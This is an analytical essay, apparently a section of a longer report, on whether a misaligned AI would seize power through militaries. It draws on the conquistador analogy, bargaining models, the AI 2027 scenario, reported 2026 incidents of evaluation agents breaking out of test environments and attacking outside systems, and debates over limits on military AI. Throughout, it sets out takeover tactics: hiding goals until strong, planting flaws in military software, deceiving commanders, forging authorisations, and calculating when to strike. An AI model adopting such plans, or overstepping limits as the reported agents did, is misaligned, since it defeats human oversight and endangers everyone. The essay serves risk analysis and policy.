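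The AI would still be vulnerable after signing the deal, because its new server farm would stand on the host's territory, guarded by the host's soldiers. Once the government had the technology it wanted, it could seize the machines or cut the power. The AI could make this less attractive by handing over its inventions a few at a time, so that the government always had more to gain by waiting. Foreign governments might also bomb the site, and the AI would depend on the host to defend it. Engineers and spare parts would be hard to find in North Korea, but its nuclear weapons make other countries reluctant to attack it.

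Shulman also describes threats against individual leaders. An AI that had broken into enough phones and computers might know where a president was at any time, and it could hire assassins with stolen money. A credible threat might make the leader cooperate, but the leader would still have to explain strange orders to ministers and generals, and could be overruled or replaced. The threat would be most useful in a dictatorship where few people dare to question orders, although such rulers also tend to have the most experience avoiding assassination.

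The AI would need fewer allies if it could make each of them stronger. Shulman recalls a casualty ratio of about 100 to 1 in the initial fighting of the American-led wars against Iraq, and he attributes much of this to accurate weapons. AI could improve aiming and piloting further, and might find the submarines and mobile launchers that countries rely on to survive a nuclear first strike. In his scenario, the allied countries quickly become too dangerous to attack, their industry expands, and the takeover then proceeds.

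Most of this would be military integration. Human crews could still drive the tanks and launch the missiles, while the AI told them where the enemy was. An international ban on robot soldiers would do little to prevent this, because the AI would rely on an ordinary army with exceptionally good intelligence.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Shulman compares this strategy to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, an analogy Kokotajlo had already worked out in more detail. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with technology and cunning that are better than its opponents', "but not that much better". In a talk on the same subject, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says he wrote the essay because people seemed to have too simple a model of how a military takeover works.

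Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a while. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city, and he came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

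Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor and gave orders through him, and he and his successors later ruled through puppets. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons, but like Pizarro, he found allies by exploiting local conflicts.

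Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons can explain all this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had more experience of this sort of conquest, and so were better at judging whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking a promise. He therefore thinks an AI might take over without any new physical technology or an unlimited ability to persuade people, if it were about as cunning relative to its opponents as Cortés was relative to his. He also notes that the conquerors spent much of their time fighting each other, so AIs might not have to be united either.

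Readers objected that European diseases explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests may require times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, which is a good reason to doubt that it explains everything. But Afonso was trying to hold ports, while Cortés and Pizarro overthrew entire empires, and epidemics helped them both.

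Dyck (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, calling it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of massive empires. One of the books, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlán as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. The Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards because it suited their own political aims, so on this view an Aztec subject might reasonably have thought that the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés. Matthew Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", since local leaders often arranged the alliances themselves.

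The numbers in Kokotajlo's own essay support the historians. Only between one in 80 and one in 200 of the attackers in the final assault were Spaniards. The attack shows that a small group can benefit enormously from another group's army, but it gives little reason to think the small group could have managed without one.

Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures, which seems too generous. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Florida had no emperor to take hostage and no empire with resentful subjects. Even successful conquests could be slow. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance of the Inca lands to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, and Restall argues that the conquest remained incomplete throughout the century.

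An AI's opponents might also know more about the threat than the Inca did. The Inca emperor let Pizarro approach because Pizarro claimed to come in peace, and the emperor had no reason to expect a kidnapping. By contrast, Japanese leaders in the 1850s had seen Britain defeat China, and over the following decades Japan built a modern army and avoided conquest. Governments today have plenty of warnings about AI takeover, although they have never experienced an attempt. They might still misjudge an AI that looked like a useful adviser to a friendly country.

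Kokotajlo thinks a conflict might pit humans against other humans who have AI advisers, rather than against robots. In this scenario, the side with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using people who obey them to put down people who don't. Such an AI would not need an automated military, but it would still need human soldiers, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to defeat them or persuade them to change sides.

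After the war, the AI could not easily deal with its allies as the Spaniards did. The Spaniards broke their agreements and gradually subjugated their allies too. They could do so partly because settlers kept arriving from Spain while epidemics kept killing the local population. An AI would have no settlers to bring in, and its allies would still have all the guns. If they found out that an AI was in charge, they might refuse their next orders. An AI adviser would therefore have good reason, once the war was won, to recommend that its allies replace their soldiers with robots.

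## Whether militaries would be the first target or the last

An AI that took power through human allies would want robots to replace their soldiers after the war, whereas a robot coup needs the robots before it starts. Writers disagree in much the same way about whether militaries would be an AI's first target or one of its last. Part of the trouble is that "first" and "last" can refer to three different things:

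1. When militaries automate. An army could replace its soldiers before civilian companies replace most of their workers, or long afterwards.

2. When an AI tries to gain control of armed forces, for example by tampering with the software in their weapons or by influencing their commanders.

3. When an AI uses armed force or threatens to use it.

Militaries could be both the first target and the last in a single plan. Suppose an AI writes the software for a country's first military robots in 2030 and hides a flaw in it. The robots have replaced most soldiers by 2038, long after machines took over the country's offices and factories, and they first disobey an order in 2040. The military is the first target if judged by when the AI hid the flaw, but the last if judged by when the army automated or when the AI used force.

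### The case for last

Shulman told Patel that by the time an AI is using robots to shoot people, it must already have escaped the supervisors who would have trained it not to. This makes the AI's own servers the first target. Methods that need more knowledge than equipment, such as hacking, come next, and armies come later because they consist largely of equipment.

This argument is good on when an AI would use force but weaker on when it would seek control. An AI that had secretly taken over its servers could start putting flaws into military software the next day, if its developer had a contract to write such software.

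Militaries also guard their systems unusually well. They expect foreign spies to attack their networks, and they keep the most sensitive ones separate from the public Internet. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described the "always/never dilemma" of nuclear forces to 80,000 Hours. The weapons must always work when the president gives a valid order and never work without one. An AI trying to launch a nuclear missile would therefore face safeguards designed to prevent unauthorized launches. Few cryptocurrency exchanges or university laboratories have comparable safeguards.

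An early attempt to control the army could also ruin a plan that would otherwise have worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 60 per cent chance of taking over if it leaves the army alone and an 80 per cent chance if it secretly controls the army. Seeking control carries a 30 per cent risk of discovery, which would end the plan. Seeking control therefore gives the AI a 56 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.8), so it does better to leave the army alone. A few years later, when the army runs on software the AI helped to write, the risk of discovery might be only 5 per cent. Seeking control would then give the AI a 76 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.8), which is better than leaving the army alone.

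### The case for first

The same calculation can favour an early attempt. Suppose that humans would almost certainly notice the AI's other preparations and send troops, so that its chance of success without the army is 10 per cent rather than 60. Seeking control of the army still gives it a 56 per cent chance, with a 30 per cent risk of discovery included. An AI in this position has to deal with the army early, because until then the army can attack everything else it builds.

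An AI attempting a takeover might only need to stop the army from acting in time, which requires much less than commanding it. An AI that sorted messages at a headquarters could hold back a warning for two days, or give bomber crews an out-of-date list of data centres. Sorting messages and passing on lists are closer to what militaries already use language models for than commanding a brigade is.

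Military guards and isolated networks are also designed to keep intruders out, and they offer much less protection against a model that the defence ministry has installed itself. That model might have influence that nobody could easily check. In Rodriguez's summary of his interview, Scharre considers an AI that estimates the chance of a surprise attack. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but surprise attacks are too rare to test such a system. He recalls VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s that looked for signs of an American attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. KGB agents had an incentive to file reports, so they filled the system with worthless ones. A misaligned AI could distort its own estimates, and its users might be no better able to detect this than VRYAN's users were to detect bad reports.

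A model on a classified network could not easily contact copies of itself outside, so it might not know whether they had started a takeover or whether the developer had caught them. Copies of one model might make similar decisions without contact because they would reason in similar ways, but they would find it hard to choose the same date to act.

### Going early or waiting

An AI planning a takeover would usually benefit from waiting. As companies and governments hand over more work, AI systems run a larger share of the economy and perhaps of the armed forces, so a later attempt may be more likely to succeed. An AI might still act early for the reasons Greenblatt gave 80,000 Hours: rival AIs, impatience and the risk that humans recover control.

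Humans might recover control if they got enough good safety research out of their AIs, or if something frightened them into a strong response. A model that already had fairly good odds while humans were slowing AI progress might act sooner out of impatience, much as people sometimes want a thing sooner even if they would lose nothing by waiting.

An AI that tries to take over early faces armies still made up mostly of humans. Shulman sees hacking, pathogens, hired criminals and deals with weaker countries as methods for this situation. If the AI can stay hidden while people build robots and factories, it needs few of these methods, because the takeover can then be almost immediate.

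Greenblatt would like safety measures to improve faster than AIs do, so that a takeover becomes less likely to succeed each year. A misaligned AI would then have to either try to take over while it was still weak, when people might catch it and learn from the attempt, or keep doing useful work until it had no chance of succeeding.

Building a robot army could give an AI a reason to delay a takeover attempt. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over today and expects better monitoring to cut this to 5 per cent next year. It has some reason to try now. But if the government plans a robot army that would raise the AI's chance to 40 per cent in three years, the AI does better to wait and behave perfectly until then. The government might take those three years without incident as evidence that its AI was safe.

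### Why promises might fail

War is destructive, so an AI and humanity might bargain instead of fighting. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, examines this possibility with a model that political scientists use to explain wars between states. Two sides compete for a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability *p* and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pot. The AI can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and humans can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to only 1 − *d*, so some division of the whole pot always leaves both sides better off than fighting.

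For example, if *p* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.2, the AI can expect 0.08 from war and humans 0.72. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.08 and 0.28 is better for both than war.

Problems arise when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose there is a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and whoever wins a war this year gets both, each reduced by a fifth. The AI is improving quickly, so *p* will be 0.9 next year.

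- If humans fight now, they can expect 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44.

- If they make peace, they can get at most the whole of this year's pot. Next year the AI could expect 0.72 from war, so it would accept no less, and humans would get at most 0.28. Their total is at most 1.28.

Humans are therefore better off attacking immediately. The AI's odds are still poor, so it would rather avoid a fight, and it could promise to take only a fifth of next year's pot. Both sides would gain if it kept the promise. But next year it would be strong enough to demand far more, so humans have no reason to believe it. Goldstein's examples of such preventive attacks include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He adds that the rising side may foresee the attack and strike first.

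The model assumes that humans know they have a rival. A government that thinks its AI is a loyal tool has no reason to start a preventive war, so an AI that is getting stronger gains a great deal by hiding its goals. The danger comes if people discover those goals while the AI is still fairly weak. They then have reason to shut it down before it improves, and it has reason to use whatever it already controls, including any weapons.

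Some things are also hard to divide because whoever holds them becomes stronger. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch and an AI's right to improve itself. If the AI accepts an off-switch, it has much less power in every later negotiation. Armed forces seem to be another example, since an AI that offered to settle for command of half the army could later use those forces to demand more.

Goldstein cites work suggesting that rational opponents can often keep the peace if power shifts gradually, and that sudden jumps are more dangerous. A country that handed a large robot force to AI within a few months would create such a jump, and would also make it harder to judge who would win a war. Countries can count each other's tanks and aircraft, as Scharre points out, but they cannot easily tell whose software is better at directing a swarm of drones. If each side overestimates its chances, there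 may be no deal that both would accept.

All this applies to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. Goldstein says the model does not apply when one side is vastly stronger, just as people do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

### What the armed forces are doing in late 2026

In December 2025, the US Department of War opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million military and civilian staff access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. Its AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project to develop AI agents for managing battles. The department has also made agreements with OpenAI and other companies to run their models on classified networks.

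The department has meanwhile excluded Anthropic, whose Claude it was already using in military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, reports that Defence Secretary (now Secretary of War) Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop these limits. In March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

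Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different results because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, holding that the second law did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. That request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it. That same day, a senior Pentagon official said the department was not using Claude for war activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

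In its account of the department's argument in court, Steptoe reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the department feared people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. That is a sensible worry for a commander. But the argument also matters for takeover, because human soldiers are a check on coups when some of them might refuse, and the department wants AI suppliers to provide models that are less likely to refuse.

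The removal order is also some evidence of how quickly a military can remove an AI it no longer trusts. The department gave itself up to 180 days, and Freedom Bunker repeats a CNBC report that the department used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In an emergency, it could presumably disconnect a model in an afternoon, but staff who relied on the model would then have to work without it, perhaps while the emergency continued.

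Nearly all of this is military integration, with people still in their posts. The autonomous weapons in service do much narrower jobs. Scharre says countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, to counter attacks too fast for people to respond to. Crews have seldom used the automatic modes in war, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries were involved in several attacks on friendly forces. At the time of Scharre's October 2025 interview, Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front, but people controlled most of them remotely, and the drones did not work together.

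Scharre expects machines to take over more of the fighting until it moves too fast for humans to follow, but he thinks this might take several decades. Militaries tend to be conservative about adopting automation, partly because they cannot know what works until they fight a war. According to Rodriguez's summary, AI accounts for about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. But Scharre also expects competition to push militaries towards automation, since a country might feel that it has to keep up with an enemy that makes decisions much faster, even if those decisions are worse.

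His estimate deserves weight because he knows how slowly the Pentagon changes. It would be less reliable if AI began to design weapons and run factories itself, since the past behaviour of human institutions is a poor guide to how fast that would go. A long war could also speed up military automation. Ukraine and Russia have learned more about drones since 2022 than most armies would in decades of exercises.

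### Which automates first

AI companies will probably automate their own work before armies and most other businesses do. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Greenblatt for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that AI companies' staff are very highly paid and understand their own work best, and that their leaders think automating it is extremely valuable. Greenblatt expects the gap to grow as AI improves, because the staff will be paid more and the leaders will be more convinced of AI's importance. He guessed in 2025 that OpenAI used about a quarter of its computing power to serve customers. If AIs could do most AI research and chips were scarce, he thinks companies might keep nearly all their computing power for themselves. A defence ministry would then have to outbid an AI company's own researchers for computing power or get the government to order the company to serve it.

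So far the evidence fits this order. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. No army has handed over a comparable share of its fighting to AI, and most companies have not gone nearly so far either. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms that reported using AI recently rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Such figures don't show whether armies are ahead of ordinary firms, because a clerk using a chatbot counts as adoption in both, and ordinary firms have no fighting to automate.

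Cyberwarfare may be an exception. According to Rodriguez's summary, Scharre expects the fastest adoption there, because software needs no fuel or spare parts and already works at machine speed. A military might therefore automate its hacking unit decades before its infantry. That unit would also be the most useful part of the armed forces to an AI with no robots, because it would give the AI a stock of secret software flaws and a legitimate reason to break into foreign computers. An AI that shared Shulman's preference for methods that need little equipment could target the hacking unit quite early.

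### What AI agents reached in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got beyond their limits and broke into or probed outside systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had also probed US government websites.

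None of these was a takeover attempt, as far as anyone has reported. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, which is serious misbehaviour but serves a small goal. A takeover would require the agents to aim for lasting power and to have some way of keeping it. OpenAI contained the agents itself, without troops, and later paused training and other work with its most capable models.

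The incidents are very weak evidence about which targets a misaligned AI would choose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because they thought it could help with their task. If the answers had been on an army's server, they might have tried to get into that instead. All the agents in these incidents worked through the Internet, so they could reach websites and company systems much more easily than tanks. We also know only about agents that somebody caught, which may be less careful than others.

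These incidents do count against the assumption that isolation and monitoring will work as planned. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A military that discovered a week late that its systems had been attacking someone might already be facing retaliation. But the incidents involved company test environments, so they are weak evidence about how well a classified military network would contain AI agents.

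### One order of events: AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, describes a takeover in unusual detail. In its "race" ending, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, but keeps using it because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's research and its computer security. It designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 |
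| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials, powerful members of Congress and military leaders |
| 2028 | The armed forces rapidly adopt Agent-5 and take humans out of the loop |
| End of 2028 | New industrial zones, which Agent-5 manages, produce a million robots a month |
| Mid-2030 | The AI releases biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors |

Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it works through ordinary politics instead because humans could probably still "pull the plug". Yet the scenario describes that month as probably the last in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. They lose that chance before the armed forces automate, because the people who could order Agent-5 stopped have come to trust and depend on it.

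Agent-5 next gains access to the military by telling American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons and promising better ones within months. The Chinese AI makes the same case to Beijing about the United States. Meanwhile, the two AIs have agreed to support each other against humans. The arms race then gives both governments a reason to build the industrial zones, although most of the zones' new capacity goes into building more factories. So military automation helps the AI partly by getting people to build robots quickly.

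In AI 2027, the AI uses force only at the very end. At a steady million robots a month from the start of 2029, robots would outnumber the world's roughly 20 million active-duty soldiers after 20 months, or after about 13 months if monthly production doubled each year. The AI waits longer than that and still does most of the killing with a pathogen. It uses drones to find people in bunkers and on submarines, where a disease spreads poorly.

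In this story, militaries automate after AI companies but before most of the physical economy. The AI gains influence over commanders soon after it takes control of its developer, and it uses weapons last.

A detailed story can show that an order of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. The forecast's authors say they explored many other branches and are not particularly attached to this one. Agent-5 is far more capable than any human by 2028, so it might have found another way to gain power if the generals had turned it down. But its political methods are fairly ordinary. The authors think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so that part is relevant to weaker AIs too.

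The scenario does not cover what would have happened if the generals had kept humans in the loop. A president who became suspicious in 2029 would then have had troops to send to the robot factories, but he would have had to become suspicious while taking most of his advice from Agent-5.

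## Whether limits on military AI are worth having if other routes stay open

A country that kept its human troops could still lose power to an AI that made a pathogen, stole a fortune or won the trust of ministers. Some writers conclude that limits on military AI are not worth the trouble. Most people lock their front door even though a burglar could break a window, but locking it would be pointless if the back door stood wide open and nobody could close it. To get from "other routes exist" to "do not bother guarding this one", the argument needs three more premises:

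1. The other routes are at least as easy for the AI.

2. People cannot guard the other routes too.

3. Effort spent on military limits would otherwise go to something better.

For a superintelligence that could invent its own weapons, other routes to power would probably be as easy as using an automated army. They look harder for an AI near human level, which might release a pathogen or get rich and still need somebody to guard its power stations. An automated army could also protect an advantage the AI had gained in some other way, in which case better civilian routes make limits on the army more valuable.

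People can also guard the other routes, at least partly. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, banks can check who really owns a company, and robot makers can secure their update systems. Suppose an AI has three independent routes, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and guarding a route cuts that route's chance to 0.1. With no guards, the AI's overall chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Guarding one route lowers this to 0.56, guarding two to 0.43, and guarding all three to 0.27. Each precaution helps more than the one before, so a limit on military AI that seems to do little by itself may do more once laboratories and banks are harder to exploit.

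If the AI gets only one attempt and picks its best route, guarding one or two routes leaves its chance of success at 0.3, and guarding the last one cuts it to 0.1. The people in charge of armies, laboratories and banks would each be right that their own precautions achieve nothing while the other routes stay open, but if they all skipped precautions for that reason, every route would stay open.

Work on military limits can take effort away from something better, depending on who does it. An alignment researcher who spends a year on drone law does a year less of alignment research, but most arms control diplomats would not have worked on alignment anyway. Political attention may be scarcer than specialists' time. If two hostile governments can manage only one serious agreement on AI in a decade, an agreement on training very capable models would cover more routes to takeover than one on weapons.

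### Keeping dangerous equipment in human hands

In *Limit intelligent weapons*, a short LessWrong post, Lucas Pfeifer argues that if malicious behaviour emerged in a future AI, automated weapons would give it "a clear vector of attack". He wants countries to agree to limit such weapons to reduce the damage. In the comments he adds that larger and longer secret operations are more likely to be discovered. An AI that finds no weapons ready for use has to build or buy them, which gives people more time to notice. He also points out that a fortune is useful only when the AI spends it, and that a government with enough weapons could destroy whatever the AI had bought. This assumes that the government still controls its own weapons, which is a good reason to limit how many of them an AI could take over.

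Most commenters were unconvinced. One called restricting access to weapons "security theater." This commenter argued that if an AI misuses its weapons, its operators will try to stop it. If they succeed, the AI was never an existential threat, and if they can never stop it, it was capable enough to get weapons for itself. The commenter concluded that giving the AI weapons does not decide the outcome in either case.

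The dilemma leaves out AIs that people could stop only if the AIs were unarmed. Suppose police could walk into a data centre and switch off an unarmed AI, but the same AI with ten robot brigades could hold the building until it had copied itself elsewhere. People would fail to stop the armed version, but that doesn't mean the unarmed version could have acquired ten brigades. The commenter has to assume that there are no AIs of this kind, or that AI will pass through this range of ability too quickly for it to matter. Pfeifer recognises the second possibility and says that if AI becomes so powerful so quickly that limiting its means of attack is not enough, the only solution is a general ban on AI research. He thinks limits on weapons have far more support and that a general ban could come later.

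The LessWrong commenter who argued that a takeover cannot reach its last step while humans control the dangerous equipment concluded more broadly that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than intelligence itself. The commenter had in mind robot factories and virus laboratories as well as killer drones. On this view, a limit on military AI is one of several controls on equipment, and the existence of other dangerous equipment is a reason to control that too. The commenter said the approach could fail if an AI were persuasive enough to undo human control, or if nobody could say in advance which equipment was dangerous. The second problem is more likely with general-purpose household robots than with missiles, which are easy to identify as dangerous.

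*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020) gives three other reasons for limits. Agreements on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing more general AI, some of the weapons could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb, and the weapons could make wars more likely to start or escalate. Aguirre writes for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on these weapons, and is not mainly concerned with an AI seizing power. But his second reason bears on takeover. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people with very little support, and an AI without human followers is in much the same position as that person.

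He estimates that small drones carrying explosives might cost $100 each to mass-produce. If half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, and enough drones to kill 100,000 people cost $40 million, less than 3 per cent of what the Bybit hackers stole. Money buys little hard power today, partly because tanks are expensive and governments control their sale. A market in cheap killer drones would change that, so restricting their manufacture and sale would hinder an AI that had money but no army.

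A commenter replied that drones at that price could fly only about 100 metres, that people could stay indoors, and that only a state could produce hundreds of thousands of killing machines. Ukraine and Russia have since built cheap attack drones in enormous numbers, so the objection about range is weaker than it was in 2020. But both are states, which is consistent with the objection about production. An AI that had to order its drones from someone else's factory would also struggle to hide an order that large, especially if such drones were illegal.

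### What limits could cost

Kyle Bogosian argues against campaigns to ban AI weapons in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepts that a hostile AI might take over automated weapons, but says a very advanced one could also use social manipulation, biotechnology, nanotechnology or its own robots, and that human precautions probably wouldn't limit it. Like Ruthenis's remark about drone armies, this argument is persuasive about superintelligence but has little bearing on weaker AIs.

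His argument about weaker systems is that military equipment is well hardened and hard to access. He adds that a machine that can reason about its duties as well as a soldier does would be about as sceptical of strange and apparently unlawful orders. Both points are reassuring about hackers, but they don't help if the machine is misaligned, because it already has access and doesn't need a strange order to act.

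Bogosian also sees a benefit in military AI. He thinks safety and ethics requirements will be strictest for machines that kill people, so armies could develop tests and standards that others then use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence against this, because the company wanted tighter limits than the Pentagon did. Secrecy would also make it harder for others to learn from the tests.

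The most serious drawback of a limit is that a rival may ignore it. In a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. Limits that only careful countries accepted could even raise the risk of takeover, by leaving the most powerful army to a country that had done the least to align its AI.

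An agreement would avoid this if both sides kept it. Bogosian doubts they would, because he reads the research on arms control as showing that it works only for weapons that are not vital to national security. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues similarly argue in conference slides that countries tend to ban weapons that are both inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently either. They expect too little support for a ban and propose limits on use, development and autonomy instead. Even starting talks can be hard. Pfeifer quotes Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, who says China's military twice refused the Pentagon's request to put reducing the risks of AI on the agenda.

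Greenblatt argued in 2024 that limits have another drawback, because robot armies might make less capable AIs useful for defence sooner. If robots lower the level of ability at which an AI can take over, they may also lower the level at which a trustworthy AI can help to prevent it. For example, developers might understand an older model well but be unable to vouch for its more capable successor. A few thousand robots controlled by the older model could then guard data centres and laboratories, and they would be immune to disease and bribes. This would work only if the older model was trustworthy and the successor could not hack its robots. Developers are more likely to meet the first condition with a weak model than with a strong one. Greenblatt's point is therefore a good argument against a total ban, but it gives little reason to put the newest model in control of robots.

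### What different limits would do

A weapons ban would help most if it covered the weapons an AI would use. Aguirre would first ban small drones that hunt people, because they are easy to abuse and offer major powers little advantage. He would probably still allow automated missile defences. Such a ban would make it harder for an AI to suppress a population or to buy a force cheaply, but it would still allow the robot tanks and aircraft that could defeat an army in a robot coup.

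Limits on autonomous weapons may also leave out weapons that an AI could take over. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) does not count a drone as autonomous if a remote human operator makes all its targeting decisions, but an AI that broke into the control link could take the operator's place. *If you are worried about dangerous AI* therefore proposes to outlaw or strongly limit remote-controlled weapons as well. This makes sense if hacking is the main worry, but it would be much harder to get governments to agree, since both sides in Ukraine depend on such drones.

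Rules that require a human to authorise force protect against a takeover to the extent that the weapon physically needs the human. If the weapon's software merely waits for an approval message, an AI that controls the software can forge the message or remove the check. A soldier who must arm each warhead by hand is harder to get around, but the AI could still win approval through deception, for example by describing a column of loyal troops as an enemy convoy. An AI that had persuaded a general would also get the authorisations it wanted. Human authorisation does little to hinder civilian routes to power.

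Separate command systems protect against a single flaw or deception spreading to every force. Suppose a country has four forces, an AI must control or disable all of them, and it has a 30 per cent chance of subverting the software of each. If all four run on the same model, so that one success is enough, its overall chance is 30 per cent. If the four systems are independent, its chance is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. Real systems would fall in between, because different companies train models in similar ways. Separation would also make military AI less useful, since much of its appeal lies in combining scattered information. But it would also hinder an AI seeking power through civilian routes, because a government that discovered the AI's secret factory would be more likely to have a force that still worked.

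A cap on the share of forces that can act without people would have a similar effect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues come close to proposing one when they write that autonomous weapons "should augment, but not replace, human-operated weapons". Countries have capped forces before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan, and held for more than a decade before Japan withdrew. But a cap on autonomous weapons could be harder to verify than one on battleships, which are hard to hide and easy to count, because a robot that needs permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't.

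A country could avoid having to count its rival's robots by setting a minimum for its own human forces. For example, it might always keep at least 50 brigades of soldiers who can fight without computer networks. This would cost money, but the country would not have to give up any weapon or trust anybody's promise. The minimum would have to rise as the country built more robots, because 50 human brigades might defeat 20 rebellious robot brigades but would probably lose to 500.

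Disclosing incidents does not change the weapons, but it makes any misalignment in them more likely to be discovered. It also addresses Khursheed and Turner's fear that warning signs will stay classified. If armies and companies use related models, disclosure hinders every civilian route to takeover as well. For example, if a model that directs drones conceals a mistake from its testers, hospitals and banks that run another version of it would want to know. Disclosure could also reveal the weakness to an enemy, but militaries could reduce that risk by reporting first to the model's developer and a few cleared outside researchers, and publishing only what the enemy could not use.

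### The rules in late 2026

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is a Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, issued in January 2023. It requires weapons to be rigorously tested and designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official explanation that "appropriate" is a flexible term, with no fixed level that suits every weapon. The primer also notes that the directive does not apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace. It would therefore not cover an AI that began with a military hacking unit.

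The directive may soon change or may already have changed. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered a rapid update, and he asks how safety would be affected if the update shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports a 90-day deadline. The revised targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

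Congress has considered firmer rules. A Senate panel approved a framework that would require weapons to have a way for humans to intervene or shut them down, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how they chose their targets, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which had not yet reached the Senate floor at the time, would also make the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Those reports would not necessarily reach the researchers best able to recognise misalignment.

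The same bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The major powers have come closest to agreeing on this limit. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. The statement is not a treaty, and it would not stop an AI from supplying a false warning that a human then acts on. It is still an encouraging sign that rivals can agree when neither thinks it is giving up an advantage.

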